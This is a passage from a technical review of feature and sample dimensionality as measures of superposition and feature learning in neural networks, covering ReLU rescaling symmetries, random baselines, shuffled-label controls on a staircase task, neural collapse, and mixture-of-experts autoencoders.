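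A score can differ from the baseline for many reasons. If training adds the same component to every column of a random 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, and this component makes up about 5% of each column's squared length, the scores fall from 0.50 to 0.15. This single common direction accounts for the whole drop, even though the low scores look like heavy sharing among all the features. A score at the baseline also doesn't show that training left a feature unchanged. A column that training has turned in an entirely new direction still scores about 0.50 if that direction is unrelated to the other columns.

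### Neurons with adjustable scales

A feedforward network has separate incoming and outgoing weights for each neuron, which makes the lengths of the vectors partly arbitrary. Because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive number α, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and offset by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states this result for any hidden layer.

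The tied autoencoder uses the same weights into and out of its hidden layer, so the incoming and outgoing weights can't be changed independently. Rotating its hidden space preserves both the function and every score.

Suppose that two neurons in a feedforward network have outgoing weight vectors of length 1 at 45° to each other. Each neuron scores 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Dividing the second neuron's incoming weights and offset by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the function the network computes, but it does change both scores. The squared projection of the second outgoing vector onto the first rises from 1/2 to 50, so the first neuron's score drops to 1/51, while the second's rises to 0.995.

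Rescaling a neuron also changes the angles between feature vectors in its own layer, because its incoming weights supply one coordinate of every vector. Two features with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal and both score 1. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by ten, the vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only 11° apart and both score 0.51. Scaling all the feature vectors to length 1 before computing the scores would therefore not solve the problem.

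Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to dimensions per feature, the average m / ‖W‖²_F, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. Multiplying all the weights by a constant can make this average arbitrarily large or small. The individual scores D_i stay the same under this uniform scaling, but they can change if each neuron is scaled by a different constant.

The relative scales also affect what a network learns. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, simulated eight ReLU neurons learning to reproduce the output of one target neuron. All eight started with the same direction and the same contribution to the output. When their relative scales were also equal, all eight learned the target direction and contributed equally to the output. In another run, Wang gave one neuron a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights,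 and the other seven the reverse. Only that one neuron learned the target direction, and the others' contributions fell to zero. Both networks computed the same function after training.

Incoming weights can be misleading, as Wang's formulas for the final weights show. In the second network, the incoming vector of the only contributing neuron has a squared length of about 0.03, while those of the seven unused neurons have squared lengths of about 32. The contributing neuron therefore scores less than 0.001 by incoming weights, and each unused neuron scores about 1/7. Using outgoing weights instead gives the contributing neuron a score of almost 1 and the others almost 0, which is a further reason to prefer columns, at least in this example.

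Normalising the weights removes the dependence on scale. We can multiply each neuron's outgoing vector by the typical size of that neuron's output, measured over a dataset. The length of the vector then reflects how much the neuron contributes to the next layer, and the two neurons at 45° keep their scores when one of them is rescaled. *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, a 2026 paper on removing neurons from trained networks, deals with the same problem in another measure. It notes that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder neurons ranked by the variance of their activations, but does not change that variance multiplied by the squared length of the outgoing weights.

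We can also correct the angles by dividing each coordinate of the vectors by the typical size of the receiving neuron's input h. With both corrections, rescaling a neuron doesn't change the scores. The drawback is that a receiving neuron that later layers don't use now counts as much as any other.

Normalisation doesn't make the scores unique either. If we replace a neuron with eight identical copies, each with an eighth of the outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. But the eight vectors are parallel and equally long, so a neuron that scored 1 becomes eight neurons that each score 1/8. Wang's two networks differ in just this way, so they would have different scores even after normalisation.

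### The same function with different hidden vectors

The examples' hidden vectors can also change while the network's function stays the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of weight changes that preserve the function affect the hidden vectors only by scaling, duplicating, or adding neurons. These operations change the Gram matrix of the examples' hidden vectors, and sample dimensionality depends only on this matrix.

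Adding a single neuron can be enough to change the scores drastically. Suppose that 100 examples have orthogonal hidden vectors of length 1, so that each scores 1. We add a neuron whose output is always 3 and whose outgoing weights are zero, so it has no effect on the network's output. Any two examples now have an inner product of 9, compared with a squared length of 10, and the scores drop to

10² / (10² + 99 × 9²) = 0.012

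Theiss and colleagues measured how freely the Gram matrix can vary by correlating its entries with those of an arbitrary reference matrix. The range of possible correlations grows with the network's width, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. For a network with 30 inputs and 31 examples in general position, the limit is the full range from −1 to 1. Their bound implies that 464 neurons beyond the minimum needed for the function are enough to get arbitrarily close to either end, and a layer of 2,000 neurons can easily have that many to spare. The result does not extend to thousands of examples with only 30 inputs, where the range may be narrower.

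Training may strongly favour some of these possible networks over others. Theiss and colleagues show that choosing the weights with the smallest total square can restore a unique Gram matrix. Under their conditions, unused neurons disappear, and each remaining neuron's share of the matrix reflects its contribution to the function. Their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer. Göring and colleagues used weight decay, which pushes towards small weights but need not reach the minimum.

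*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports that when ReLU networks start from small weights, the lengths of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors stay nearly equal throughout training. This is because gradient descent with very small steps conserves the difference between the two squared lengths.

Göring and colleagues' network starts out balanced in its first three hidden layers, where the squared lengths of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors both average about 1, but not in the fourth, where each neuron's single outgoing weight has an average square of 1/2,000. They also trained with the Adam optimiser and different learning rates for different layers, so the conservation law does not strictly apply. Comparing the two lengths after training would check the balance directly.

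### Spare width and accidental sharing

The wide network has no shortage of dimensions, which is how Scherlis and colleagues explain why features share them. In its first layer, 30 columns have 2,000 dimensions available, so all of them could score 1. Their scores can total at most 30, the number of features, despite the 1,970 extra dimensions. In the later hidden layers, each of the 2,000 columns could also have its own dimension, but the scores of random columns add up to only half of the possible total. A score of 0.50 in these layers can therefore arise without a shortage of dimensions or a learned arrangement, although Elhage and colleagues describe every score between 0 and 1 as superposition.

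With the column reading, we can never find more features than dimensions in any hidden layer. It counts one feature for each input or each neuron in the previous layer, whatever the network represents. With the row reading, the first layer has 2,000 vectors in 30 dimensions, but 2,000 is the number of neurons, not the number of features.

When a layer has more dimensions than features, overlaps between feature vectors may also do no harm. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear readout with its own weights can reduce the error without changing the overlaps. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, as 30 random vectors in 2,000 dimensions are, their leverage scores are all 1, and a suitable linear readout recovers every feature exactly from h. The ReLU complicates this, because the next layer receives ReLU(h) rather than h, but feature dimensionality is still a weak indicator of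 interference in such a layer.

Features can also share dimensions by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) argues that random initial weights can assign several features to the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. The autoencoder in the paper has at least as many neurons as features and is trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. This penalty strengthens a feature's largest weights relative to its others, until a single neuron represents the feature.

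With m neurons, two given features have a chance of 1/m of starting out strongest on the same neuron. In about half of these cases their weights have opposite signs, and the final ReLU can then tell the two features apart. The network has no reason to separate them, so the arrangement survives. With n features, there are about n²/2 pairs, and so the expected number of shared neurons is roughly

n² / (4m)

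Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed with this estimate, which falls from 64 shared neurons in the narrowest network to 4 in the widest. Each shared neuron holds an antipodal pair, whose features score 1/2, as they do in Elhage and colleagues' second plateau, where the pairs formed because there were too few dimensions.

With 2,000 neurons, the same rule would predict about 0.1 shared neurons for 30 features and about 500 for 2,000 features. But it may not hold in a feedforward network. In the experiments, only one feature was active at a time, so two features sharing a neuron never interfered. Göring and colleagues' inputs are never zero, so two inputs on the same neuron always affect it together. Their network also used ordinary weight decay, which does not favour concentrating a feature in one neuron.

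Training networks of several widths can help separate the two causes. Sharing caused by a shortage of dimensions should end once there are enough of them. Accidental sharing should decline gradually, in proportion to 1/m, and involve different features when the initial weights change. The random baseline also rises towards 1 as the layer gets wider, so a rising average score doesn't prove that either kind of sharing has declined. Counting pairs with cosines close to −1 is a more direct test.

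### Scoring examples at different dataset sizes

As in the two-dimensional autoencoder, the average sample score cannot exceed m/T once the number of examples, T, exceeds the number of neurons, m. This limit matters because Göring and colleagues compared training sets of different sizes, including 100 and 20,000 examples. In a layer with 2,000 neurons, 100 examples could all score 1, but the average over 20,000 examples cannot exceed 0.1.

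The limit is much lower in the first layer. Before the ReLU, its hidden vectors are combinations of 30 columns and one vector of offsets, so they span at most 31 dimensions. The average score is at most 0.31 for 100 examples and 0.0016 for 20,000.

Scoring the same number of examples every time removes this effect. For instance, we could draw 100 examples at random from the larger training set, compute their scores using only those 100, and repeat this several times. (Comparing true and shuffled labels at one dataset size doesn't need this adjustment, since T is the same for both networks.) But a small sample can hide an arrangement that involves the whole set. In Henighan and colleagues' autoencoder, the memorised examples formed a regular polygon, and ten corners picked at random from a regular thousand-sided polygon would look irregular.

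### Before or after the ReLU

Göring and colleagues define a layer's hidden vector as h, the vector before the ReLU is applied. Using ReLU(h), which the next layer receives, could give very different scores. This choice doesn't arise in the tied autoencoder, because its hidden layer has no ReLU.

Take 100 examples whose values of h are independent Gaussian numbers in 2,000 neurons. These are random vectors, so before the ReLU each scores about 2000/2099 = 0.95. The ReLU then sets the negative numbers to zero, and the resulting vectors all lean in the same direction because none of their entries is negative. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, give the formula for a very wide layer with random weights. If two vectors enter the layer at an angle θ, the cosine of the angle between them after the ReLU is

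(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

For orthogonal vectors this is 1/π, or about 0.32. Each of the other 99 examples then adds about 1/π² to the denominator, and the score falls to

1 / (1 + 99/π²) = 0.09

The ReLU alone thus reduces the score by a factor of about ten.

Using h instead of ReLU(h) avoids this effect only in the first layer, because every later layer computes h from vectors that have already passed through a ReLU. The following table shows the results of applying the formula repeatedly to a network with random weights and no offsets, for 100 random inputs with 30 entries of +1 or −1.

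| Hidden layer | Average sample dimensionality before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The scores fall with depth even though the network has learned nothing. Jakub and Nica show that the angle between any two inputs shrinks towards zero as a random ReLU network gets deeper. It shrinks faster than the formula predicts when the depth is comparable to the width, but the difference is negligible with four layers of 2,000 neurons.

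Each layer therefore needs its own random baseline, computed for the same examples and the same choice of h or ReLU(h). The untrained network provides one directly. However, the baseline can be related to performance. Jakub and Nica trained 45 network designs on three image datasets and found that designs with smaller predicted angles at initialisation tended to have lower test accuracy. Dividing out the baseline when comparing networks of different depths may remove a difference that matters for performance.

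Another option is to subtract the average hidden vector from all the examples first. In the Gaussian example, this brings the score after the ReLU back up to about 0.94. But it would also remove any learned direction that all the examples share, and the results would no longer be comparable with the original autoencoder's scores, because Henighan and colleagues did not centre its hidden vectors.

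### Features in the deeper layers

In the first layer, each column belongs to an input with a known meaning. Göring and colleagues' target function depends on only eight of the 30 inputs, so we know which columns should matter. In the later layers, each column belongs to a neuron of the previous layer. That neuron may respond to several properties of the input, or to a combination with no simple description, so the column's score may not be the score of any feature. Göring and colleagues themselves object that the relevant input features are generally unknown, which makes it hard to check whether the scores are right.

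Because the task is artificial, we can look for the features that it requires. The target is a sum of eight terms, each either +1 or −1. Some terms are single inputs and others are products, such as input 2 times input 7. We can estimate a term's direction in a deeper layer by averaging the hidden vectors of the examples where the term is +1, subtracting the average where it is −1, and halving the result. Different products of independent random inputs are uncorrelated, so with enough examples this difference isolates the chosen term. The eight estimated vectors can then replace the W_i in the formula.

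Sampling noise limits the method when data are scarce. With 100 examples, noise alone gives each estimated vector a squared length of about 1% of the hidden vectors' total variance, which may exceed the squared length of a weakly represented term's vector. A score near 1 is also little evidence that the network has learned to keep the terms apart, because even eight random vectors in 2,000 dimensions score about 0.997. A low score would be informative, but only if the vector is long enough to stand out from the noise.

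The list of terms may also be incomplete. Thirty inputs have more than a billion possible products, and a network may compute some that are not in the target as steps towards the target's terms. When the labels are shuffled, the eight terms no longer determine them, and the network may rely on whatever distinguishes individual examples.

Natural data does not come with a list of features. Researchers can estimate features from the activations, as Bereska and colleagues do with sparse autoencoders, but the scores then depend on the estimation method as well as on the network.

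## Staircase functions with true and shuffled labels

Göring and colleagues built their artificial task to test whether common measures of feature learning indicate how useful the learned features are. They separate feature learning strength (how much training has changed a network's hidden representation) from feature quality (how much the learned features improve predictions on new data). In their view, the existing measures capture only strength, and a network can have high strength but no quality. They tested feature and sample dimensionality alongside two kernel-based measures.

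### The feature learning gap

Measuring quality requires a comparison with a model that cannot learn features, and Göring and colleagues use the network's own linear approximation. Let θ stand for all the weights and offsets, and θ_0 for their values before training. For small changes,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + (θ − θ_0) · g(x)

Here g(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight, calculated at θ_0. The approximation is a linear model whose features are the entries of g(x). Training changes how much each feature counts, but never the features themselves. The model depends on the inputs only through the inner products K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′), which make up the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. For training inputs X with labels Y, its prediction for a new input x is

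K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

which is a weighted sum of the training labels. The feature learning gap compares this model with the network, using the same T training examples for both:

gap(T) = test error of the NTK − test error of the trained network

A large positive gap means the network gained a lot from changing its features during training. If the gap is zero, the network may still predict well, because its initial features may already suit the task. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network and its NTK had similar test errors until the training set reached about 10,000 images. On the staircase task, a network with four hidden layers of 400 neurons overtook its NTK at about 1,000 examples, and its error then fell orders of magnitude below the NTK's. For wide enough networks, this crossing point did not depend on width.

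### A target built from eight products

The inputs z_0 to z_29 are each +1 or −1, and the target is

f(z) = z_7 + z_7z_2 + z_7z_2z_0 + z_0z_4 + z_7z_4z_5 + z_7z_3 + z_1 + z_7z_4z_3z_2z_1z_0z_6

The function has the merged-staircase property, which means its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one input not found in earlier terms (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022, *The merged-staircase property*). The formula above lists the terms in such an order, with the new input last in each. The final term is a product of seven inputs and adds z_6.

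Göring and colleagues print the condition as "at least one" new input. This must be a mistake, because the single product z_1z_2z_3 would then qualify, and Abbe and colleagues give it as an example of a function without the property. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because every term in the order above adds exactly one new input, so the function satisfies the correct definition.

The small steps help a network because a term it has already learned makes the next one easier to detect. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(w_2z_2 + w_7z_7 + …) and the target contains z_2z_7. This term's contribution to the gradient for w_2 is proportional to the average of z_2z_7 × z_2 = z_7 over the inputs that activate the neuron. If the neuron does not yet depend on z_7, this average is zero and the term has no effect on w_2. Once the neuron has learned z_7 and is active mainly when z_7 = 1, the average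 is close to 1 and w_2 changes quickly. With z_1z_2z_3 alone, a neuron would already have to depend on two of the inputs before the term had any effect on the weight of the third.

Abbe and colleagues proved a theorem about this difference. With d inputs, any linear method with fixed features, including the NTK, needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either z_1z_2z_3 or the staircase z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3. A network with one hidden layer can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to d, but it can't learn the single product from that many. The proof assumes that the network sees each example once. Göring and colleagues trained deeper networks for thousands of passes over the same data, so the theorem motivates their task but doesn't strictly apply to it.

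The NTK can learn almost none of the product of seven inputs in this experiment. There are 2,035,800 ways to choose seven inputs from 30, and the products are uncorrelated. Because the initial weights are random, the NTK fits no one of these products better than the others on average. Its prediction is a combination of T functions, one per training example, so it lies in a space of at most T dimensions. On average, such a space contains at most T/2,035,800 of each product's variance, or about 1% for 20,000 examples. The NTK's mean squared error is therefore at least about 0.99, even if it learns the other seven terms perfectly.

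### The logic of the control

For the shuffled-label control, Göring and colleagues randomly permuted the labels among the training examples. This keeps the inputs and the list of labels the same but removes any relation between them. The networks in the dimensionality experiment had about 12 million weights, ample capacity to memorise 20,000 arbitrary labels, but nothing they learn from such labels can help with new inputs.

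If a measure reflects feature quality, its values should differ clearly between networks trained on true labels and those trained on shuffled labels. A measure that fails this test cannot be a general indicator of quality. Passing is weaker evidence, because shuffled labels are also harder to fit, so a measure that responds only to how far the weights moved could still separate the two networks.

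### Opposite patterns in the first and final layers

Sample dimensionality did not distinguish between true and shuffled labels. Feature dimensionality did at 20,000 examples, but in opposite ways in different layers.

| Training set | Test loss | Feature dimensionality in the first layer | Feature dimensionality in the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, true labels | 6.3 | no clear pattern | similar to shuffled labels |
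| 100 examples, shuffled labels | 9.5 | no clear pattern | similar to true labels |
| 20,000 examples, true labels | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | most scores near 0, a few clearly higher | spread out |
| 20,000 examples, shuffled labels | 6.4 | no such pattern | most scores near 0, a few clearly higher |

In the first layer, the network that generalised had high scores for a few important features and almost none for the rest, as one would hope. The share of first-layer scores equal to zero also rose around the dataset size where networks start to outperform their NTK. In the final layer, however, the network that had only memorised its labels had the concentrated scores, so concentration there is not a reliable sign of good features.

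The main text describes the first layer, while the histogram caption describes the reverse pattern and gives a conclusion about the final layer. Since the text cites the same histograms, a labelling mistake is possible. The two descriptions could also both be correct, because the text reports that the first-layer pattern dissolves in deeper layers. The "final layer" is presumably the last hidden layer, because the output layer has only one neuron. Its 2,000 columns of weights would share one dimension, so nearly all would score close to zero.

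The test losses are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. The eight terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the labels have variance 8, and a model that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 8. A network trained on shuffled labels should do no better on average, since its guesses are unrelated to the test labels. A loss of 6.4 is therefore too low for an ordinary mean squared error, though it would fit the common convention of halving the squared error. Göring and colleagues do not name the loss for this experiment, but the gap between 6.4 and 2 × 10⁻⁷ is large under either convention.

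If W_i is the column of weights leaving input i, weight decay plausibly explains the first-layer result. The network needs only eight of the inputs to compute the target, so weight decay can shrink the columns of the other 22. With shuffled labels, all 30 inputs help distinguish the training examples, and all 30 columns stay long. In such a wide layer, a score near zero probably means that a column is short, rather than that it shares its direction with other columns. The squared lengths ‖W_i‖² alone would then identify the eight inputs, and the part of the formula that measures sharing would add little.

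Other properties of first-layer weights can separate the two kinds of label on natural data. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) compares two MNIST classifiers, one trained on real labels and one on shuffled labels. Both had more than 99% training accuracy, but their test accuracies were 98.3% and 9.9%. In the weight matrix between the pixels and the 512 hidden neurons, the share of eigenvalues outside the range expected of a random matrix was 6.4% with real labels and 76% with shuffled labels. The difference persisted when the networks had the same training loss. So the weights can contain information about generalisation even when the distribution of sample scores does not.

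### Hidden vectors that look the same for any labels

Labels can affect sample dimensionality only through the arrangement of the hidden vectors, and true and shuffled labels can lead to the same arrangement.

An idealised classifier illustrates this exactly. When researchers keep training a classifier after it has fitted every training label, its last hidden layer often undergoes neural collapse. The hidden vectors of each class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly around their common centre. Suppose that there are K classes with N training examples each, and that the class vectors have length 1 when measured from the centre. Even spreading means that the inner product between any two classes is −1/(K − 1). In the denominator of an example's score, the N examples of its own class contribute 1 each, and the N(K − 1) other examples contribute 1/(K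 − 1)² each, so the total is

N + N(K − 1)/(K − 1)² = N + N/(K − 1) = NK/(K − 1)

Every example therefore has the same sample dimensionality:

D = (K − 1)/(KN)

For ten classes with 5,000 examples each, D is 0.00018. Permuting the labels changes which examples share a point, but not how many, so all the scores stay the same.

Real networks can come close to this case. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that the collapsed arrangement is the only global minimum of a simplified classifier whose last hidden vectors can take any values. In its experiments, large enough networks also collapsed when trained on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. On correctly labelled images, three training algorithms all led to collapse, but with notably different test accuracies. Sample dimensionality in the last hidden layer can therefore be nearly identical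 in networks with different test accuracies, even without shuffled labels.

The calculation measures the vectors from their centre, while the original formula does not. If all the hidden vectors also share a common component, the scores depend on its size, which could differ between true and shuffled labels. The staircase network also predicts a number, not a class. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) reports a corresponding effect in regression, in which the last hidden vectors of a network with one output collapse onto a line. If an example's position along that line is proportional to its label y_i, its score is

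D(X_i) = y_i² / Σ_j y_j²

With 20,000 examples and an average squared label of 8, every example with the label 4 scores 16/160,000 = 0.0001. Shuffling the labels changes which examples get each score but not how many do, so the two histograms are identical.

Göring and colleagues used weight decay, which the regression study found necessary for collapse. Earlier layers may collapse too, as Rangamani and Unal (2026) observed in several types of model in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*. But the first layer of the staircase network receives the same inputs whatever the labels, and nothing forces its hidden vectors onto a line. Collapse therefore explains why sample scores can agree in the later layers, but it probably doesn't explain why they agreed everywhere.

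Scoring new examples could help distinguish a staircase network that has learned the target from one that has memorised shuffled labels. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that collapse often occurred on the training set but not on the test set. Larger training sets weakened collapse on the training examples and strengthened it on the test examples. If a network has learned the target, new examples should take the same positions on the line as training examples with the same label. If it has memorised shuffled labels, it has no rule for placing new examples, so their scores may be distributed differently.

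Collapse might also produce the concentrated final-layer scores. Rangamani and Unal found that the weights of collapsed layers align with the few directions that the hidden vectors occupy. If a matrix with 2,000 columns has nearly collapsed to one direction, its scores add up to about 1, so most are close to zero and only the longest columns stand out. This pattern can arise with any labels, though it looks like a network with a few important features. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that stronger collapse can accompany higher test error in regression.

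This explanation would require the network with shuffled labels to have collapsed further than the one with true labels. In related networks with 400 and 1,000 neurons per layer, Göring and colleagues found similar eigenvalues for the last layer's hidden vectors with both kinds of label. This makes a large difference in collapse less likely.

### Changing the output scale

Göring and colleagues also trained networks whose output was divided by γ = 0.0001 instead of 1, and found that the feature dimensionalities moved closer to 0. They take this sensitivity as further evidence that the score does not measure quality.

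With a small γ, tiny changes to the weights produce large changes in the output, so a network can fit its labels while its features hardly change. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez et al., 2024) calls this the lazy regime, in which the network behaves like its NTK. With a large γ, the weights must move much further, and the hidden representation changes substantially.

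A lazy network should keep roughly the scores of its random initial weights. For columns, those are about 0.99 in the first hidden layer and 0.50 in the later ones, so lazy training alone would not push the scores towards 0. The choice of optimiser may be responsible. Atanasov and colleagues used plain gradient descent and found that the best learning rate shrinks in proportion to γ² when γ is small, or by a factor of 100 million for γ = 0.0001. Göring and colleagues used Adam, which divides each gradient by an estimate of its typical size, and they list the same base learning rate for both values of γ. Each step at the smaller γ therefore moves the weights about as far as at the larger γ, but changes the output up to 10,000 times as much.

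The network's initial output matters too. Dividing an ordinary initial output by 0.0001 without a correction puts it in the thousands, while the labels lie between −8 and 8. Atanasov and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a frozen copy of the initial network. If the staircase networks had no such correction, training would first have removed a huge error common to many examples. That could add a shared direction to the weight vectors, which lowers every score. Whatever its cause, the shift shows that feature dimensionality depends on the training setup. The shift counts against the score as a measure of quality only if the test error stayed the same, and Göring and colleagues report no test losses for these networks.

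### Two measures based on kernels

The same control gave mixed results for the change in the NTK. Göring and colleagues define this change as 1 minus the centred kernel alignment, a similarity score between 0 and 1, between the NTK before and after training. The measure did not separate true from shuffled labels for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. On the staircase task with γ = 1, it rose at about 3,000 examples for true labels but not for shuffled ones. With γ = 0.01, the difference disappeared.

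The paper gives conflicting accounts of the test error at γ = 0.01. According to the caption, it did not change correspondingly, but according to the main text, the learning curves for true and shuffled labels also became indistinguishable. If the text is right, the networks stopped generalising when the measure stopped distinguishing true from shuffled labels, which supports the measure. A near-zero error with up to 20,000 examples also requires a substantial change in the NTK. If the NTK had hardly changed during training, the network would have behaved much like its linear approximation, whose squared error on this task is at least about 0.99.

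The other measure uses the inner products between hidden vectors in the last hidden layer, as sample dimensionality does. These inner products form a kernel whose eigenfunctions are uncorrelated functions of the input, ordered by how much of the hidden vectors' squared length they account for. Göring and colleagues count how many eigenfunctions are needed to explain 95% of the network's output. A low count indicates strong feature learning. The count did not distinguish between true and shuffled labels on either dataset, presumably because a few eigenfunctions can also explain the output of a network that has memorised random labels.

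When they asked how well the same eigenfunctions explained the true target instead of the network's output, the result closely followed the test error. This is partly true by construction. If the first k eigenfunctions explain a share Π of the target's variance, the best linear readout from them has a squared error of

(1 − Π) × variance of the target

For the staircase function, a share of 95% leaves an error of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. The measure succeeds because it includes information about what the network should have learned, which the other measures lack. This also limits its use, since anyone who knows the target on new inputs can calculate the test error directly. However, the measure can still show which parts of the representation contain the useful information.

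Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, found the same distinction without shuffling training labels. They changed the first ten pixels of MNIST images to encode the correct digit during training and a random digit during testing. A fully trained network relied on the code and generalised poorly, while a network with only its last layer trained used the whole image and did better. The fully trained network's output depended on just ten features. By the usual criteria it had learned features strongly, but those features were irrelevant to the true target.

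### How far the result extends

One title of the paper by Göring and colleagues states that feature learning "is decoupled" from generalisation. The evidence from the two dimensionality measures is narrower than that claim. It comes from one staircase function and one network design, and Göring and colleagues judged the histograms by eye, without calculating a correlation between the scores and the test error or the gap. The results rule out reading feature dimensionality as a measure of quality in every layer and at every γ. The rise in zero scores near 1,000 examples suggests that it might still track quality in the first layer when everything else stays fixed.

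Studies that vary feature learning strength directly also find that it affects test accuracy. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, trained image classifiers to at least 99% training accuracy and found the best test accuracy at an intermediate strength. For one network on CIFAR-100, moving from the default output scale to the best one raised accuracy from 53.57% to 59.76%. Weaker feature learning led to overfitting, while excessive strength aligned the neurons too closely with particular directions in the training data. The correlation between strength and accuracy could be near zero despite this effect, because accuracy first rises with strength and then falls.

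The relation also depends on the data. When Atanasov and colleagues supplied fresh examples throughout training, networks with large γ eventually matched or outperformed those with γ = 1. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), networks trained on artificial clusters had nearly identical test accuracy at five levels of strength, but a geometric measure of how easily their hidden vectors could be separated ranked all five correctly.

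Defining quality relative to a kernel adds another complication, because the gap depends on how well the NTK does. A network with a test error of 0.1 has a gap of 0.9 if its NTK has an error of 1, but a gap of 0 if its NTK also reaches 0.1. The gap can even be negative, since a network that learns features can do worse than one that keeps its initial features. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* attributes such cases to representations that become too sparse for targets that vary smoothly or not at all along some input directions. The staircase function was a favourable choice for producing large gaps because fixed features are poorly suited to it. On CIFAR-10 with fewer than 10,000 images, a measure could fail to track the gap simply because the gap was small.

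## Mixture-of-experts and language models

The staircase network's inputs and target were known, but nobody has a list of a language model's features. Researchers must therefore choose something to stand in for the features, and the choice affects what they measure. Many language models also split their weights between experts, so a feature can have a different dimensionality in each expert. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson studied these differences between experts in toy networks whose features were known.

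### An autoencoder split into experts

A mixture-of-experts network contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each input. Chaudhari and colleagues built one from tied ReLU autoencoders. Each expert e has its own m × n weight matrix W^e and offsets, and produces its own reconstruction of the input.

The router gives each of the E experts a weight that depends on the input. It keeps the k experts with the largest weights and rescales their weights to sum to 1. The network's output is the weighted sum of their reconstructions.

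In a mixture-of-experts model, each feature has one vector W_i^e and one dimensionality D_i^e per expert, and the usual formula for D_i^e includes only vectors from that expert. When only one expert processes each input (k = 1), features in different experts cannot interfere.

The scores within an expert add to at most m, so the total over all experts is at most E × m. Both the split networks and the ordinary dense ones came close to their limits. When the experts are very narrow, being close to the limit is weak evidence about the effect of training. In an expert with one hidden dimension, each score is a squared weight divided by the sum of all the squared weights, so the scores add to exactly 1 even if the weights are random.

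To compare whole networks, Chaudhari and colleagues used the number of features per dimension, the inverse of Elhage and colleagues' average:

(1/k) Σ_e p_e ‖W^e‖²_F / m

where p_e measures how much the router uses expert e. They trained four kinds of network on 100 equally important features, all with 20 hidden dimensions in total.

| Network | Experts | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Share active |
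|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| Split | 4 | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| Split | 10 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| Split | 20 | 1 | 5 | 25% |

The dense network had the most superposition, measured as features per dimension, and superposition fell as the number of experts grew. The dense network also had the lowest reconstruction loss at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts.

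The formula is harder to interpret when several experts are active. Chaudhari and colleagues describe p_e as the average router weight, which sums to 1 across the experts, and also divide by k. Suppose five experts are active with equal weights. If only one of them represents a feature, its output is multiplied by a fifth, so its vector needs a squared length of about 5 to reproduce the feature. Dividing by k corrects for this. But if all five represent the feature with squared length 1, the correction is wrong, and an expert that uses its only dimension for one feature is counted as having a fifth of a feature per dimension. The individual scores D_i^e are unaffected, because they don't change when all the vectors in an expert are scaled together. The comparison between the dense network and the one with four experts is also unaffected, since both have k = 1.

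### The share of active experts

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the share of active experts, which they call network sparsity, characterises these networks better than the sparsity or importance of the features. Their evidence comes from smaller experiments with two or three features, one or two dimensions per expert and one active expert. For each combination of feature sparsity and importance, they trained ten networks and kept the one with the lowest loss. The comparison above can't support their conclusion, because the share of active experts is nearly the same in all three split networks.

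In the dense networks, small changes in sparsity or importance could abruptly change whether the last feature was ignored, shared a dimension or had one to itself. With two or three experts, most of these abrupt changes disappeared, and features within each expert tended to share dimensions less. However, each additional expert added its own weights, so the total number of dimensions grew as the active share fell. The extra dimensions, rather than the smaller active share, might explain the reduced sharing. Varying k while keeping the number and width of the experts fixed would separate the two explanations.

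The features' properties still mattered. When the features differed in importance, experts gave whole dimensions only to important ones.

With enough experts, a router can remove the need for features to share dimensions. If at most two of 20 features are active together, a network could have a separate two-dimensional expert for each of the 190 possible pairs. Each feature would have a dimensionality of 1 in every expert that represents it, but the network would need 380 dimensions for 20 features.

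An expert's dimensions are also available only when the router selects that expert. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each. Of the 1,000 experts, 387 had exactly one feature with a dimension to itself. On average, these experts processed 18% of the inputs in which their feature was active, and 67% of those in which it was the only active feature. When the router initially assigned each expert its own group of features, these figures rose to 24% and 100%.

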